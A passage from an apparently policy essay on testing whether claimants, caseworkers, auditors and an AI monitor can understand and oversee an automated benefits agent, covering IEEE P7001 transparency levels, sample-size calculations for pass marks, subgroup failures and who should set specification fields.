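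The most detailed scheme is an engineering standard. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft with five groups of readers: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. For a robot's users, level 1 is a manual, and level 3 is a function that explains what the robot has just done. For accident investigators, level 4 requires a log of the reasons for the robot's main decisions. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the final version keeps separate levels for each group, and its group of expert advisers includes people who advise on administrative actions. A benefits appeal would probably count as an administrative action.

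An assessor using the draft checks whether a feature is present, not whether anyone understands it. The first letter the cleaner received would arguably reach level 3 because it explained what the agent had just done, but it left her unable to contest the hold. The draft handles scope better. In a worked example about a hospital vacuum cleaner, the manufacturer has to justify leaving out the higher levels. A specification for the benefits agent should also justify what it leaves out, for instance by recording why claimants don't have to predict the agent's decisions.

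ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) classifies the information that different readers might need, which could help a drafter fill in the access field. Anthropic's public and internal risk reports serve two readers who differ mainly in what they may see. But none of these specifies how many readers must succeed.

### What 14 readers out of 14 can show

Suppose the regulator wants evidence that more than 80% of claimants can use the letter. The tester begins by imagining a letter that only just falls short, with exactly 80% of claimants able to use it. One claimant drawn at random would succeed with probability 0.8, and two in a row with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. For 14 in a row, the probability is

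0.8^14 = 0.044.

A letter that isn't good enough would therefore get 14 out of 14 less than one time in 20. The 95% confidence describes how rarely the test passes a bad letter, not the probability that this particular letter is good. Thirteen out of 13 would not be enough, because 0.8^13 is 0.055.

The tester can allow one failure by recruiting more people. With 22 readers, a letter at exactly 80% would get at least 21 successes with probability

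0.8^22 + 22 × 0.2 × 0.8^21 = 0.007 + 0.041 = 0.048.

The first term is the chance that nobody fails. The second is the chance that exactly one person, who could be any of the 22, fails. To show that more than 90% understand, all 29 people in a group of 29 must succeed, since 0.9^29 = 0.047. By the same reasoning, the 16 out of 20 required for a medicine leaflet shows only that at least about 60% of patients can answer the question.

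These small tests rarely pass bad letters, but they often fail good ones. The table gives the chance of passing for two letters that really are above 80%.

| Successes required | If 90% of claimants can use the letter | If 95% can |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 14 | 23% | 49% |
| 21 of 22 | 34% | 70% |
| 87 of 100 | 88% | Over 99% |

A developer with a good letter would want to pay for 100 readers, but one with a poor letter might prefer to repeat the cheap test until it passed by chance. If exactly 80% of claimants can use a letter, a developer that makes 20 separate attempts to get 14 out of 14 has a 59% chance of passing at least once. The regulator should therefore make developers register each test before it starts, and should count the failures.

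Testing 14 auditors at five days each would take 70 working days for a single file, which is too expensive, so the specification uses three. If all three succeed, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that more than about 37% of qualified auditors would, since 0.37^3 is roughly 0.05. That is weak evidence about auditors in general, but I would accept it for the auditor and not for the claimant, because an auditor who can't follow the file can refuse to sign until the developer explains it.

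The AI monitor isn't a sample from any group, so the randomness has to come from the errors it is tested on. Twenty-nine claims with a fifth payday would test the same fault 29 times, so the tester should draw 29 errors at random from a long, secret list of different kinds.

### A failing group inside a passing total

Suppose 80% of claimants read the office's language confidently, and 90% of them can use the letter. The other 20% read with difficulty, and only 40% of them can. The overall rate is

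0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80.

Among 40,000 claimants, 8,000 can't use the letter, and 4,800 of those belong to the smaller group. That group makes up a fifth of the claimants but accounts for three-fifths of the failures. If the confident readers' success rate rose to 95%, the overall rate would rise to 84%. Auditors with a large enough sample would then certify the letter as above 80%, although most of the people who read with difficulty still couldn't use it.

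To prevent this, the specification requires the pass mark in "each group". Five groups therefore need at least 70 readers instead of 14, and if 95% of every group could use the letter, there would be only a 3% chance that all 70 readers would get it right. With 100 readers in each group, the same letter would almost certainly pass, but the developer would have to find 500 people. A letter that 90% of every group could use would pass all five tests about half the time.

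Adding groups makes it harder for a good letter to pass, but no easier for a bad one. A letter that falls short in any group still has to pass that group's test, and has less than a 5% chance of doing so.

A tester who needs 87 successes out of 100 can avoid some of the cost by stopping as soon as 14 people have failed. In a group where only 40% can use the letter, that would take about 23 readers on average, so it makes sense to start with the group most likely to struggle. The regulator has to choose the groups before testing, since a developer who chose them afterwards could merge the weak readers into a stronger group.

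Some groups will be too small to test. If only a dozen claimants read a particular translation, the office can't recruit 14 of them, and would do better to phone each one with an interpreter.

### Who sets the fields, and when they change

The developer shouldn't set any of the specification's fields, because a developer that could choose the reader could pass almost any test. It should still state which reader it designed for. The fields require different kinds of authority, since whether a claimant counts as an overseer is a political question and how to set a monitor is a technical one.

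| Field | Who should set it | When to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The legislator | When the law changes, or the system starts to affect new people |
| Knowledge | The benefits regulator, using the office's rules | Whenever those rules change |
| Tools | A standards body, with the regulator fixing the version | Every two years, after running the old and new tools side by side |
| Access to information | The legislator, with a court or regulator deciding disputes about secrets | When the law changes |
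| Time | The regulator, as a minimum | Every year, after checking the office's logs |
| Task | The legislator in outline and the regulator in detail | After any serious error that the task didn't cover |
| Pass mark | The regulator, after public consultation | On a fixed date, and never between a test and its result |

A general standards body can't do much more than this. The draft European standard on human oversight is "not specific to any particular sector", according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, so its committee has no reason to know about the four-week rule. The committee could usefully standardise how testers recruit readers and count their answers. Winfield and colleagues expected other committees to write more precise versions of their standard for particular fields.

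Public comments on the European draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA (2025), had already issued its own guideline on human oversight to fill the gap, and promised to update it as the standards developed. The guideline, dated December 2025, refers readers to a draft that covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. It soon needed updating, because human oversight had a separate draft by August 2026.

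Someone also has to decide whether new requirements apply to systems already in use. Under the ATRS, a public body needn't move an old record to a new version of the standard unless it has to update the record anyway. Canada's directive on automated decisions was stricter. After its fourth review, departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring older systems into line, a year after the deadline for new ones (Etemad, 2026, *SCITUS*). A year's notice seems better for the benefits agent, because otherwise claimants' protection would depend on when the office bought it.

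An update to the agent can also make old test results out of date, even if the specification stays the same. Under the ICO's checklist, organisations should record every update and how it affects the model's outputs, and a regulator could use that record to identify which tests to repeat.

### When one reader passes and another fails

Suppose the auditors and the monitor pass, the caseworkers narrowly pass, and the claimants fail. Averaging the four results would hide the claimants' failure, just as the overall rate hid the weaker readers. Winfield and colleagues treat their groups as independent and think it is misleading to call a system simply "compliant", so they report a separate level for each group. Separate levels are enough for a buyer comparing products, but a regulator also has to decide whether the agent may go on holding people's money.

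The agent should pass all four tests to get a full certificate, because each reader can catch errors that the others miss. In May, the agent wrongly holds 3,000 weekly-paid claims. If 80% of those claimants can contest the hold, 600 can't. If caseworkers miss one in ten of those, 60 people go unpaid, assuming the two kinds of failure are unrelated. They may not be, since a confusing payroll record could mislead both the claimant and the caseworker. If the claimants' test were waived, the same caseworkers would leave up to 300 people unpaid.

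A failed test needn't always mean switching the agent off:

- If the claimants fail, a caseworker should check each hold before it takes effect, and phone the claimant if she confirms it.
- If the caseworkers fail, the agent should lose its power to hold claims. It could still recommend holds, and the office would have to accept some overpayments while the developer fixed the screen.
- If the auditors fail, a new agent shouldn't go into service. One already in use could have a few months to complete its file, as long as the people handling daily claims can still catch its mistakes.
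- If the monitor fails, the office could try a better one for daily use, or cut the number of claims until its staff can check a large enough sample. The certificate would still depend on the dated monitor in the specification.

The developer then has to make sure that a repair for one reader doesn't harm another. Putting the agent's full calculation on every screen to satisfy the auditors might make the caseworkers worse at noticing mistakes, as happened in the apartment-price experiments. Both groups should retake their tests after any change to a screen they share.
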